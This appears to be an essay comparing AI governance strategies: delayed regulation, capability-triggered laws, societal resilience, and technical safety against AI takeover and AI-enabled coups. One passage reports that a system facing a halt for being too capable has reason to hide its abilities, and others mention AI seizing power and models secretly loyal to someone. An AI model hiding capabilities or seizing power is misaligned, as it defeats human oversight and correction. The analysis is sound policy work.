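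Winter and Bullock want governments to mostly wait to regulate but start preparing now, an approach they call radical optionality. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that governments will have to oversee it because of its military uses. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so they want governments to spend almost without limit on information, staff and flexible legal powers. They write that if governments wait until the risks are obvious, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

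This window closes because institutions are slow, while the one in the closing-window argument closes because the opponents of reform grow stronger. Capacity helps more with slowness than with opposition, since a well-staffed agency still can't use a power that Congress never grants.

As a rough calculation, suppose a law written in five years would be worth 100, but one written today would be worth only 60 because of its mistakes. If both would last equally well, waiting is better as long as the chance of enactment falls by less than two-fifths. If that chance is 50% today, it would have to stay above 30%.

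LawAI has suggested a compromise in which legislators pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In one example, the rule would take effect once an AI system could judge whether the law covers a given model, with error rates of at most 1% and for at most $10,000 per model. The compromise would offer a commitment to people who want regulation and a delay to those who fear it.

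LawAI concedes that an administration opposed to regulation could stall by never declaring that the condition had been met. Legislators could also replace the rule before it took effect, as they did in Colorado. The mutualism paper analyses another problem with triggers based on an AI system's capabilities. If people would halt a system for being too capable, the system has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is well disposed towards people.

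Winter and Bullock also defend their measures as politically realistic. In April 2026 they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. By November, voters in some Ohio towns had banned data centres. These bans are far smaller in scope than a national moratorium, but judgements about what is realistic can go out of date within months.

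They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents. Someone more worried about the state than about AI companies might want to go further and limit what officials can do with AI before giving them more staff and information.

### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued earlier for the same approach. Most efforts to manage AI risk try to change what AI systems can do or who can use them, whereas adaptation changes the society around those systems. People repeat this process as AI improves.

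This priority makes the most sense if AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If problems like this keep AI out of high-stakes work for decades, institutions will have time to adapt.

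Resilience measures are also hard to block. A city can keep staff who know how to run its water system without AI, and a newspaper can use models from several companies. Neither needs 60 votes in the Senate. But most of these measures protect people from harm, such as losing clean water during an AI failure, without giving them more political influence.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide more time, but object to measures that preserve existing arrangements for their own sake, such as bans on AI legal advice. The same objection applies to a rule that people must approve government decisions, unless the rule specifies which decisions need approval and why.

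### Technical safety and sudden power grabs

80,000 Hours ranks the risk that AI systems seize power as the most pressing problem, though it also puts extreme power concentration in its highest tier. If AI systems took control, the tax code wouldn't matter. The mutualism paper supports a similar order. Once people have no leverage, only the AI's own concern for them can keep them as well off as before, so leverage is mainly useful for giving people time to make AI trustworthy.

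In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call the risk of AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Safeguards against coups have a stricter deadline than most economic safeguards. They must be ready by the time AI can meaningfully help someone planning a coup, whereas a tax introduced two years late still raises money.

Much of this work helps with several problems. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues point out that security inside AI companies, and audits that check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone, protect against both coups and AI takeover. People also can't easily switch from one kind of work to another. A campaign-finance lawyer who stopped working on disclosure laws wouldn't quickly become a good alignment researcher.

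The priorities do conflict over how many AI developers there should be. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer with no rivals would face less pressure to neglect safety. But that developer, or the government controlling it, would be much harder for anyone else to restrain.

### Beliefs that would change the order

| Someone who expects | Has most reason to start with |
|---|---|
| Odds of reform that fall fast, and laws that last | Binding protections |
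| Odds that fall slowly, and serious mistakes in early laws | State capacity and flexible legal powers |
| Slow adoption of AI, and harms that no single law can prevent | Resilience |
| AI that could seize power, or help someone do so, within a few years | Technical safety and preventing power grabs |
| Odds that fall fast, and laws that don't last | Resilience and limits built into AI systems |

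The last combination is the most awkward for the closing-window argument because it makes legislation both urgent and nearly useless. Technical limits might outlast a law if removing them made the AI less reliable or alerted many people, but whoever trains the next model can leave them out.

A reader who wanted binding laws first might switch to radical optionality if early rules failed because they were badly drafted. It would make sense to switch the other way if governments hired plenty of experts and AI companies then blocked every bill those experts recommended. Evidence of slow AI adoption wouldn't by itself justify delay, since AI companies can gain political power anyway.

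People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on some first steps. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) compares a forecast of very rapid progress with the view that change will be gradual. It recommends transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to track AI progress, and it opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own. Those recommendations don't include taxes or public ownership, and reformers who want either still have to guess how much time they have.
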